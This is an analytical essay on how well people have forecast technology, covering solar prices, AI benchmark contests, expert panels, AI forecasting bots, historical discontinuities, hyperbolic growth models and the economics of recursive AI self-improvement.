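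Prices have fallen less steadily since 2020. Solar panel prices rose in 2021 and 2022, when the purified silicon they contain became scarce, and then roughly halved in 2023 as Chinese factories made far more panels than buyers wanted. The average price of battery packs rose in 2022 for the first time since BloombergNEF's records began in 2010, then resumed falling the next year. Such short-term swings are to be expected in a random walk with drift, but a few years of prices can't confirm forecasts that run to 2050. Panels are also now a small part of the cost of a solar plant, and the land, labour and grid connections that make up the rest have no comparable history of getting cheaper.

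### From a price to its consequences

Even with a perfect price forecast, most of what people want to know would remain uncertain. Suppose we know for certain that a product will become ten times cheaper. People will buy ten times as much if sales rise in inverse proportion to the price, but a hundred times as much if sales rise with the inverse square of the price. Towns, jobs and habits would change very differently in these two cases, even though the price curve is the same.

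Wise found that Americans' predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than their predictions about the technology itself. *Futurism's Track Record*, a post that gives one reader's judgement of old technology forecasts and is not a systematic survey, similarly suggests that futurists were often right about what would become feasible, usually too optimistic about when, and little better than anyone else at foreseeing the long-term social consequences.

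The economist Nathan Rosenberg collected cases in which even the people closest to an invention misjudged its uses, and *Lack of imagination can stifle progress* includes some of them. One of his favourites was the laser. Lawyers at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, at first saw no reason to patent it because it seemed to have nothing to do with telephones. Lasers now carry most of the world's long-distance calls and internet traffic through glass fibres, but nobody could make clear enough glass until 1970, so the lawyers would have had to foresee a second invention as well. Kahn and Wiener did better in 1967, when they mentioned "light pipes" among the ways to carry cheap communication, although engineers were already discussing the idea by then.

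Cheap solar panels have had surprising effects too. In 2024 Pakistan imported about 17 gigawatts of panels, more than a third of the capacity of all the power stations on its grid. Families, farmers and factories bought them because grid electricity had become very expensive. As they used less of it, the power companies had to recover their fixed costs from the remaining customers, which gave those customers a reason to buy panels as well. A forecaster with a good cost curve could have known years earlier that the panels would be cheap. To foresee these effects, she would also have needed to know about Pakistan's electricity prices and the contracts its government had signed with power stations.

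## How accurate have forecasts of AI been since 2021?

People who forecast AI often have to predict scores on a test that is only a few months old, whereas people who forecast solar power could use decades of prices. If the event horizon thesis holds anywhere, it should appear first in AI, with forecast errors that grow from year to year and forecasters who increasingly disagree. Since 2021, researchers have collected enough dated, numerical forecasts to check this.

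### The 2021 contest

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, who leads an AI research group at Berkeley, set up a contest on Hypermind, a platform that pays professional forecasters for accuracy. Contestants predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. One benchmark was MATH, a set of problems from school maths competitions. The best score at the time was 6.9%, and the contestants expected 12.7% by June 2022. The actual score was 50.3%, according to Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting One Year In* (2022).

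The contestants had expected a score just above 50% in 2025, and Steinhardt had found even that surprisingly high. They also expected 57.1% on MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exams, but the result was about 68%. Progress was slower than they expected on only one of the four benchmarks, a test of whether a system can still recognise pictures altered to fool it.

Part of the MATH error was bad luck, because the record score came out on the day the forecasts fell due. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty contestants could express. But Steinhardt had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, a group with a strong record, which used software without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even in 2026.

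Forecasters might have done better by looking at how quickly scores rose on earlier benchmarks when those were new. A commenter on Steinhardt's post pointed out that scores on LAMBADA, an older language benchmark, had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its release. Few teams have tried a new benchmark, so one good attempt can raise the top score a lot.

Forecasts for the following year were much more accurate. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6%, and Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) reports that this was near the middle of the range he had predicted. The median forecast on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, was slightly too high at 76.3%. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were still far too low.

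### The persuasion tournament

The largest set of forecasts from 2022 comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity and tried to change one another's minds. Some were experts and others were superforecasters, generalists with excellent records in earlier contests. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament and later scored the 38 of its 172 questions that had been settled. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred.

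| What happened | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If the four outcomes had been independent, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a one in 32,000 chance of all four happening. They weren't independent, because better language models raise all four scores, so it may be fairer to count this as one large mistake about language models than as four separate ones.

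The same forecasters who underestimated progress in AI overestimated it in climate technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters also expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, but they removed only 0.01 million. So the forecasters did not underestimate technological progress in general.

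Two crude rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend, did at least as well as the typical individual forecaster across all 38 questions. The institute explains that many of the questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such rules. The whole group's median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but there was no evidence that it beat extending the trend.

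### The expert panel

The institute now surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked them to forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of very difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years early.

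This result looks worse than it is because the problem set was so small. According to a reader's comment on the post, it had only 15 problems, so 14% meant about two of them and 33% meant five. Earlier models had solved three between them, but none had solved more than one. Three extra problems don't amount to five years of progress in programming, so the result reflects a poor benchmark as much as poor foresight.

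The panel next underestimated how quickly AI would manage longer tasks. In April 2026 the best 80% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five, was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

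The experts' forecast of 3.4 hours is almost exactly what METR's original estimate of a seven-month doubling time would give, though they may not have calculated it this way. At the newer rate of doubling every four months, the horizon would reach about six hours by December. One model's score is also a noisy measure.

### Forecasters who expected fast progress

People who already expected rapid progress have made more accurate forecasts. The AI Digest, an online publication about AI, asked 421 people, including its followers, to predict scores for the end of 2025. Half of them thought that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the outcomes. The table adds the 2021 MATH forecast and the panel's coding forecast. The last column is the actual gain divided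 by the forecast gain, so 1 is a perfect forecast and a higher number means forecasters expected too little progress.

| Benchmark | Score at the time | Forecast | Outcome | Actual gain ÷ expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | 6.9% | 12.7% | 50.3% | 7.5 |
| RE-Bench (machine learning), end of 2025 | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software), end of 2025 | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.8 |
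| Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.7 |
| OSWorld (using a computer), end of 2025 | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.4 |
| FrontierMath (hard maths), end of 2025 | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 1.0 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), end of 2026 | 7% | 14% | 33% or more | 3.6 or more |

The errors in the last column don't rise over time, which they should if foresight were collapsing, and the largest is the oldest. But the three groups of forecasters were very different, so the table can't prove that anyone improved. The AI Digest may simply have asked people whose general view of AI happened to be right for 2025.

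Some forecasts have predicted faster progress than occurred. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small research group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over programming and then becomes superintelligent during 2027. Early in 2026, the group reported in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace.

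The scenario predicted that OpenAI's valuation would reach $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. It took six months, until October, which is about a third of the predicted pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, at about $20 billion a year rather than $18 billion. At the overall pace of 65%, events that the scenario placed 21 to 33 months after publication would take 32 to 51 months, which moves its takeoff from 2027 to between late 2027 and mid-2029.

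The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90%, with about 75% as the working figure. But this second grading leaves out the mid-2025 benchmark predictions that the first included, among them one of the clearest misses (a forecast of 85% on SWE-bench Verified, against an actual 74.5%). The first grading would also have given 75% if it had averaged individual predictions instead of categories.

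Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, told the podcast AXRP in 2026 that it traded some plausibility for detail, and that its dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. Lifland's own median for a superhuman programmer was 2030. More importantly, most of the predictions the group has graded so far concern trends that were already under way. It is too early to grade the bold part, in which AI research speeds itself up and leads to superintelligence.

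Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, has instead seen AI progress faster than she predicted. In January 2026 she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80% chance of managing by the end of the year, and five harder ones that she put at about 20%. By mid-August, scoring with help from AI models, she judged that milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted (*Hurtling through 2026*, 2026). Models had solved every problem in that year's mathematical olympiad and finished a Pokémon game. But no one had found an AI that could organise a wedding for 100 guests, and she wasn't sure that one could yet organise a child's birthday party.

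Her probabilities may still prove accurate. They implied that about four easy tasks and one hard one would be done by December. In August she counted two easy ones as done, a third as probably done and a fourth as close, and thought the hard maths task had been done "in spirit".

### Money, jobs and public opinion

Forecasters in the 2025 survey did worse on questions about the effects of AI. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of the year, but it reached $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, and it grew almost fivefold. The forecasters also expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did.

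These errors are harder to correct because they go in both directions. A forecaster who has underestimated benchmark scores for several years can raise the next estimate, but there is no such simple rule for one who has set revenue too low and public concern too high. The AI Futures Project also overestimated public concern, and calls this the biggest error in its predictions. The scenario had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects by mid-2026, which doesn't seem to have happened.

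Epoch suggests that forecasters did worse on social effects partly because they had less good data to extrapolate from. Revenue and public concern also depend on the decisions of customers and voters. The State of AI Report, an annual review of AI research, industry and politics, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, nearly all for the following twelve months. It got 33 right, or 48%. That is close to the 45% of the 1967 forecasts for the year 2000 that Albright's judges rated correct, but hit rates depend on how bold the predictions are, and the report's publishers have a reason to make bold ones to attract readers.

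Most forecasts about jobs are too recent to score. In the institute's panel, the median expert expected new hires with up to one year's experience to stay at about 7% of hiring by the 15 largest technology companies until 2040. Superforecasters expected 10%. The share was 15% in both 2019 and 2023, so it had halved in about two years. Predicting no change is a sensible best guess when nobody knows which way a number will move, but this share typically changes enough each year to make that guess weak.

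### Why the dates run from 2028 to 2050

Forecasts of when AI will match people differ by decades, and many of them describe different events. The earliest dates usually refer to an automated coder. The AI Futures Project defines this milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to write code. In the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for it from late 2029 to mid-2028.

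Metaculus users once expected "weakly general AI" in 2027, but by July 2026 their median forecast was August 2028. The question requires a single system to pass a conversation test, a language puzzle and a school maths exam, and to learn an old Atari game quickly. The conversation test follows the Loebner Prize, a contest that hasn't run since 2019, so the date could slip simply because nobody holds the test. A harder Metaculus question also requires, among other things, a robot that can assemble a model car. In February 2026, users gave even odds that its criteria would be met by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard*.

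| Milestone | Who | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo, April 2026 | Mid-2028 |
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus users, July 2026 | August 2028 |
| 80% success on software tasks that take an expert eight hours | Panel's superforecasters, experts and public | 2028, 2030 and 2037 |
| General AI, including the model car | Metaculus users, July 2026 | October 2032 |
| AI that outperforms a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost | Panel's superforecasters and experts | 2047 and 2050 |

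The same panel members answered two of these questions, which allows a rough comparison. The experts put the software milestone 20 years before general AI, but they and the superforecasters differ by only three years on when general AI will arrive. So the definition affects the forecast more than the choice between these two groups does.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. The median expert gave a 25% chance of general AI by 2039 and 75% by 2065, a gap of 26 years. The panel only began in 2025, so it can't show whether disagreement has been growing.

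The 2050 date also depends on a condition that people tend to omit when they quote it. The experts gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that general AI exists, and 2050 is the median only if that happens. The overall chance by 2050 is therefore about 40%, reaching 50% in the late 2050s. The AI Futures Project's dates are conditional too, since they assume that development goes as fast as is technically possible, with no deliberate slowdown.

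A forecast of even one narrow milestone can depend on a number that nobody has measured well. The AI Futures Project's simplest model starts with how much AI speeds up programmers today, and assumes that the extra speed keeps doubling until programmers work 20 times as fast. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers 2 times as fast and that the extra speed doubles every five months. The extra speed then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, so the model's date is spring 2028. METR's experiment with programmers suggested a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though METR thought this too low. Starting from 1.2 moves the date to spring 2029. Anthropic's staff estimated their own speed-up at 4 times, and starting from 4 moves the date to autumn 2027.

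Short-term accuracy hasn't shown whose long-range view to trust. In the 2025 survey, people who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as people who expected them later. In the persuasion tournament, forecasters' accuracy on the settled questions was likewise almost unrelated to their beliefs about the risk of catastrophe by 2100.

### AI systems as forecasters

AI might improve foresight as well as make it harder, and it has become good at forecasting very quickly. In February 2026, Metaculus (2026) projected that AI would overtake its user community by April and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. The first date was slightly early. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes AI in May as approaching the community but still far behind the professionals. The professionals also beat the bots in Metaculus's spring contest, in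 which the bots could not see the professionals' forecasts.

AI results in the Metaculus Cup, which is open to anyone, improved within months. In the spring a bot run by Metaculus came 33rd of 1,130 entrants, and also 33rd among the 54 entrants who answered more than three-quarters of the questions, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026). AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer Cup, which ended on 5 September. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on his bot.

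The questions suit machines that can read a great deal. They included whether a hantavirus outbreak would infect at least five people who had not been on a particular ship, and what Brent crude oil would cost. In an earlier Cup, an agent read Ethiopian election results in Amharic, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026). The best human forecasters don't always enter, and the post calls the results "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions", though its writer works with Preseen, the company behind the agent.

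Researchers dispute how to read the main rival test, ForecastBench, which the Forecasting Research Institute runs. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI systems had reached parity with superforecasters. But some of the questions come from prediction markets, where people bet on events, and forecasters can see the market's price before they answer. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) compared 527 forecasters with that price and found that none had reliably beaten it, after correcting for the number of comparisons. Without that correction, about 26 of 527 unskilled forecasters would seem to beat the price by luck at the usual 5% threshold. Parity on those questions may therefore mean little more than that people and machines both stay close to the price.

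These contests cover a few months at most, while the event horizon thesis is about years. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that the questions settled so far lean towards the shortest periods. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in saying this, but ten-year forecasts do take ten years to test. Tetlock's 25-year results cover only human forecasters.

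The clearest gain so far is in cost. A forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the startup FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. At that price, a town council could ask a hundred questions about its own plans that no public contest would include. Many would be conditional, such as what happens to traffic if the council closes a street. The institute found about a year ago that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, according to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. It is now testing the systems on a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see the effect.

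Like human forecasters, AI systems have underestimated AI. In the summer of 2026, the best human and machine forecasters gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous open problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. Astral Codex Ten lists this among the cases where they underestimated AI. Some experts told the blog that all these misses could be one correlated error, like the tournament's four, and that forecasters should expect ordinary accuracy later. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from a base rate and adjusting it slightly works badly for AI, and that reasoning from a big idea, such as the steady gains from larger models, works better. If they are right, forecasters need a different method for AI, but they can still try to foresee its progress.

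The institute's researchers told the blog that prompting a forecasting system to assume that AI will advance quickly just makes it raise all its estimates for AI, without working out what else would follow.

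## Is the present change a break with the past or a continuation of it?

If forecasters underestimate AI year after year, they may be too cautious about a trend that is still intact, or the trend may have broken. Telling these apart requires a rule for how far a trend must depart from its past before it counts as broken.

### Measuring a jump

AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI may develop, searched the history of technology for sudden breaks. According to Discover magazine, it measured each one by how many years the same progress would have taken at past rates. If a score has been rising by 5 a year and one invention adds 60, that invention is worth 12 years of progress. If a quantity grows by a percentage instead, doubling every ten years, an invention that multiplies it by eight is worth three doublings, or 30 years.

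Nuclear weapons are the clearest case of a break with the past. In an illustration by Grace (2015), a weight of explosive that could destroy one tree stump in the year 800 could destroy a little over three in the 1930s and about nine thousand a decade later. The first threefold rise took more than 1,100 years, and a further 3,000-fold rise at that pace would take roughly 8,000. Grace put the jump at about 6,000 years of earlier progress, and AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* gives about 7,000. These figures are based on an exponential trend. A straight line through the same two points would put the jump at about five million years, so its estimated size depends heavily on the curve one fits to the earlier data.

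Whether a change counts as a break also depends on the measure. The atomic bomb was an enormous advance in explosive power per kilogram, but AI Impacts found no clear advance in power per dollar. The jump in power per kilogram is still hard to dismiss. AI Impacts' *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* points out that even if bombs had improved gradually over the few years between the discovery of fission and the first detonation, explosives would have advanced by about a thousand years' worth of progress every year.

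By 2020 AI Impacts had examined 37 trends. It found ten events that clearly advanced a trend by more than a century of progress at its earlier rate, and five more that advanced one by between ten and a hundred years. Another 48 looked like jumps of ten years or more, but the earlier trends were too unclear to be sure. The ten clear jumps of more than a century included the atomic bomb, the first transatlantic telegraph cables, the first intercontinental missile, a ceramic that superconducts at far higher temperatures than earlier materials, and the George Washington Bridge in New York, which almost doubled the record for the longest span.

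Ten jumps in 37 trends, some of them covering centuries, is already a low rate, and it probably overstates how often jumps happen, because AI Impacts offered rewards of $50 to $500 for examples of sudden progress. Particle accelerators, by contrast, show no jump equal to more than ten years of progress on any of the three measures in AI Impacts' *Historical Continuity of Progress*.

Most of these jumps also did little to make the future harder to foresee. The George Washington Bridge carried more cars across the Hudson, as its planners intended. The *Great Eastern*, an iron steamship of 1858 also on the list, was so large that nobody built a longer ship for four decades. It lost money carrying passengers and later laid the transatlantic cable of 1866, a job nobody had designed it for.

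### AI on the same test

Scores on a single AI benchmark can rise sharply within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles with no instructions, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, the best AI system scored 0.5%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, so the two scores are comparable.

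The division isn't meaningful here because the test has almost no history. If the best systems had taken a year to rise from zero to 0.5%, a gain of 62 points would equal 124 years of progress at that rate, made in under six months. Any new test on which scores start near zero will produce similar figures as soon as a system begins to solve it.

A percentage score also moves slowly near 0 and 100 and quickly in between. If we treat each score as a chance of success and convert it to odds, the odds were about 1 to 199 in March, 1 to 2.3 in late July, when Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%, and 1.7 to 1 in early September. They roughly tripled every month in both intervals between scores. Three scores can't establish a trend, but they are compatible with steady progress through the range where the percentage changes fastest.

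Scores also depend on the harness. On the same day in September, Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's features for managing long tasks. The difference between the two harnesses' scores was larger than the gain from March to July.

Combined indexes rise much more evenly. Epoch's index rises about 15 points a year, so a jump equal to ten years of progress would require a single model to score about 150 points higher than the last. The whole rise from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-6 Astra was 36 points. An index averages many tests that leap at different times, which partly evens out the leaps. That makes it a better guide to general progress, though it could also hide a real jump in one important ability.

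AI progress has sped up, with Epoch's index rising almost twice as fast since 2024, but so far there has been no sudden jump like the atomic bomb. *Will AI undergo discontinuous progress?* calls this kind of change "continuous, but fast", following the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects AI to be another, faster step in a pattern of accelerating growth that began thousands of years ago. If he is right, continuous progress could still lead to extreme change.

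### How growth can reach infinity

Slate Star Codex's *1960* (2019) gives the example of a world that starts with 100 million people in the year 1 and takes 1,000 years to double its population, with each later doubling taking half as long as the one before. The second doubling takes 500 years, the third 250, the fourth 125 and so on. All the doubling times add up to 2,000 years, so the population would double infinitely many times by about the year 2000.

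This is hyperbolic growth, and a short equation describes it:

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Y is the size of whatever is growing, a is its growth rate when Y is 1, and b sets how the growth rate changes with size. If b is zero, the growth rate is constant and growth is exponential. If b is negative, the growth rate falls as Y gets bigger. If b is positive, the growth rate rises as Y gets bigger, and Y follows the curve (1 − abt)^(−1/b), which reaches infinity when t equals 1/(ab).

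The table takes a as 0.03, or 3% a year, and b as 0.5, with Y equal to 1 at the start.

| Year | Y | Growth rate at that moment | Y with plain exponential growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 3% | 1 |
| 19.5 | 2 | 4.2% | 1.8 |
| 33.3 | 4 | 6% | 2.7 |
| 43.1 | 8 | 8.5% | 3.6 |
| 50 | 16 | 12% | 4.5 |
| 60 | 100 | 30% | 6.0 |
| 66 | 10,000 | 300% | 7.2 |
| 66.7 | Infinite | Infinite | 7.4 |

Nothing physical can become infinite, so the pattern the equation describes must end before year 67. The equation gives no information about what would replace it.

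Hyperbolic growth also gives the event horizon thesis a better mathematical basis than exponential growth does. Suppose two economists disagree about whether b is 0.4 or 0.6. After 20 years their curves stand at 1.99 and 2.10, a difference too small to distinguish from noise in real statistics. But the curve with b at 0.6 reaches infinity in year 56, and the other does so in year 83. As the curves approach infinity, a small error in measuring past growth therefore produces a very large error in the forecast.

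### Doomsday on a Friday

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and two colleagues fitted a curve of this kind to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. They reasoned that most animals compete for food as their numbers grow, whereas people communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might grow faster. Their best fit put b at almost exactly 1, which means the growth rate doubles whenever the population does. They calculated that the curve would reach infinity on Friday 13 November 2026, give or take five and a half years.

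The exact date was mostly a joke, according to Slate Star Codex, and TIME's *Doomsday in 2026 A.D* reported at the time that von Foerster didn't believe in a literal infinity. He wanted to argue for controlling births. But the fit was serious, and it had been stable for a long time. Von Foerster calculated that, using population figures from their own times, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110, and Napoleon to within 30.

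The curve continued to fit population growth after 1960. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that in 1994, halfway to the 2026 date, the world population was slightly larger than the curve predicted.

| Year | Population on von Foerster's curve | Actual population |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 billion | 3.0 billion |
| 1975 | 3.6 billion | 4.1 billion |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion |
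| 2000 | 6.9 billion | 6.1 billion |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion |
| November 2026 | Infinite | 8.3 billion |

The cause of the model's failure was much older than the sudden break in the table suggests. The growth rate of the world's population peaked at just over 2% a year in the 1960s and has since fallen below 1%. For three decades after this change, someone who watched only the total population could have thought the model still worked.

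*End of the world in 2026?* faults the model for setting no limit on resources. That criticism of the equation is fair, but shortages didn't stop the growth. Birth rates fell furthest in countries with plenty of food, as fewer children died, more girls stayed in school and contraception spread. For most of history, larger populations had more ideas, which helped produce more food, which supported still more people. This loop broke when families began to spend higher incomes on things other than having more children.

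### Three readings of economic history

Economists have looked for the same pattern in output. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, fitted a hyperbolic equation with random shocks to estimates of world output since 10,000 BC. His median date for output to become infinite was 2047. He didn't expect that to happen, but he took the result as a sign that the long-run pattern is unstable and that another acceleration is possible, with AI as a plausible cause.

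The hyperbolic curve fits recent decades badly. It implies that growth should be speeding up, but world output grew by about 5% a year in the 1960s and by about 3% in recent years. Ben Garfinkel, a researcher who examined this literature in 2020, argued that the figures for most of the distant past are little better than guesses, and that they fit a few long periods of steady growth about as well as they fit one accelerating curve.

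In 2000 Robin Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 exchange about Vinge, estimated that the world economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people lived by hunting, every 900 years once they farmed, and every 15 years under industry. By these estimates, growth became nearly 280 times faster at the first transition and 60 times faster at the second. If a third transition sped up growth by a similar factor, the economy would double in three weeks to three months.

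Hanson and Roodman describe much the same history, but Hanson divides it into separate periods of exponential growth, each faster than the last, while Roodman fits a single unbroken hyperbola. Over a long enough period, a series of ever steeper exponentials looks like a hyperbola, but the two accounts differ in what they imply about the present. On Roodman's curve, growth should visibly accelerate before anything dramatic happens. On Hanson's account, decades of steady growth are normal before a transition, so the steady growth since 1950 is no reason to think one isn't coming. His pattern rests on only two transitions, which is very little evidence for the size of a third and hardly any for its date.

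In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, first circulated in 2015, the economist William Nordhaus tested whether a break was coming by asking how easily computing can substitute for everything else in the economy. If half the time a job takes is spent thinking and half is spent on physical work, making the thinking instant only doubles the speed of the job. Further progress in computing then adds nothing, because all the remaining time is physical work. Growth can explode only if cheap computing can replace the slow parts as well.

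Nordhaus listed signs that should appear if the economy were approaching an economic singularity, such as accelerating productivity and rapidly rising wages. Most were absent. Two were present, a growing share of income going to the owners of capital and a growing share of capital consisting of information technology, but at the rates he measured the economy would take about a century to reach a singularity. His data end before generative AI, but productivity growth has since recovered only to its post-war average, so repeating the test today would probably give a similar answer.

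### When AI does the research

The best argument for a break is that AI could restore the loop that failed in the 1960s, when greater wealth stopped producing more people. As an AI company grows richer, it can run more copies of a program that does research. The copies don't need twenty years of schooling, and if they find a way to make the program better, every copy improves. Bloom and colleagues showed that each advance takes more researchers than the last, which severely limits progress when the researchers are people but much less so when they are software.

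In 2026 the laboratories published figures that suggest this has started. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* puts Claude's share of the code the company merged in May at over 80%, up from a few percent before February 2025. The company later reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, though its own models made that judgement. It also compared Claude with human researchers on choosing the next step in real research. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April.

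In July, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing power used by coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, described an OpenAI chart in which the daily cost of the median researcher's agents rose from near $0 in February to about $600 in late August, or about $150,000 over a working year. Most of the rise came in a few weeks from late July, and Willison's best guess is that staff had just been given the model later released as GPT-6 Astra.

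Merged code and spending are inputs to research, not discoveries, and each company chose which figures to publish. But companies rarely spend as much on computing for each researcher as on a salary without getting some benefit, so the figures are at least evidence that the staff find the agents useful.

In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects AI research to become automated from end to end, which he thinks would lead into a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". He gives a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028. His version of the event horizon thesis is more precise than most because it has a cause, a date and a probability, and it leaves everything before the horizon open to ordinary forecasting.

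### How strong is the loop?

AI can help improve AI without making progress accelerate indefinitely. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating even if companies stopped adding people and computing power. In the equation above, this happens if b is greater than zero. In most industries, from farming to computer chips, b has been well below zero. I. J. Good thought that a machine able to design better machines would unquestionably cause an intelligence explosion, but in this model it might not, because useful ideas could get harder to find faster than the machines improve.

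The test multiplies three numbers together, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is more than 1.

1. **The return to research**, or how much algorithms improve when research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so Cunningham and colleagues set this at 1.
2. **The effect of better algorithms on ability.** Making training 2.7 times more efficient adds about 6.5 points on Epoch's index.
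3. **The effect of ability on research**, or how much more effective research becomes with each extra point. Nobody has measured this.

For the product to exceed 1, the third number must be more than 1 divided by 6.5, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet this condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than about 15%.

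Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate the actual figure by counting the 16 index points gained since February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear speed-up. Anthropic's staff estimated this year that Claude makes them four times as productive, which works out at about 9% per point. The table extends the calculation to other speed-ups. The third column shows the share of each improvement that the loop returns as a further improvement, and the last column adds up all the rounds.

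| Speed-up over 16 points | Gain per point | Share returned each round | Total effect of an improvement of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of a METR staff survey of technical workers) | 2% | 0.14 | 1.2 |
| 2 times (high end of that survey) | 4% | 0.28 | 1.4 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 9% | 0.56 | 2.3 |
| About 12 times | 15% | 1 | No limit |

Cunningham and colleagues think that four times is very likely too high. But the third row shows that a loop can more than double the effect of each advance without ever sustaining itself, so the twofold acceleration that METR's researchers estimated at Anthropic would not show that an explosion had begun.

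The 9% is also an average over a year and a half, and the effect is probably rising. If the first 12 points doubled productivity and the last four doubled it again, the recent gain would be about 17% per point, which is over the threshold.

The threshold is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year, but they also cite an estimate of tenfold. With the tenfold figure and the same growth in effort, the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. If algorithms improve only threefold a year but effort is now growing tenfold, which the surge in spending on agents makes conceivable, the threshold rises to 32%. They call their calculation very rough, and their conclusion that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is a reasonable best guess that could easily be wrong in either direction.

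Bottlenecks could also stop a loop that had passed the threshold. Suppose that training a model has two equally expensive steps and AI can make only one of them cheaper. Making that step ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Making it free cuts the total by half, and progress then stalls because the other step costs as much as before. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a "growth spurt", which would at first look like the start of hyperbolic growth.

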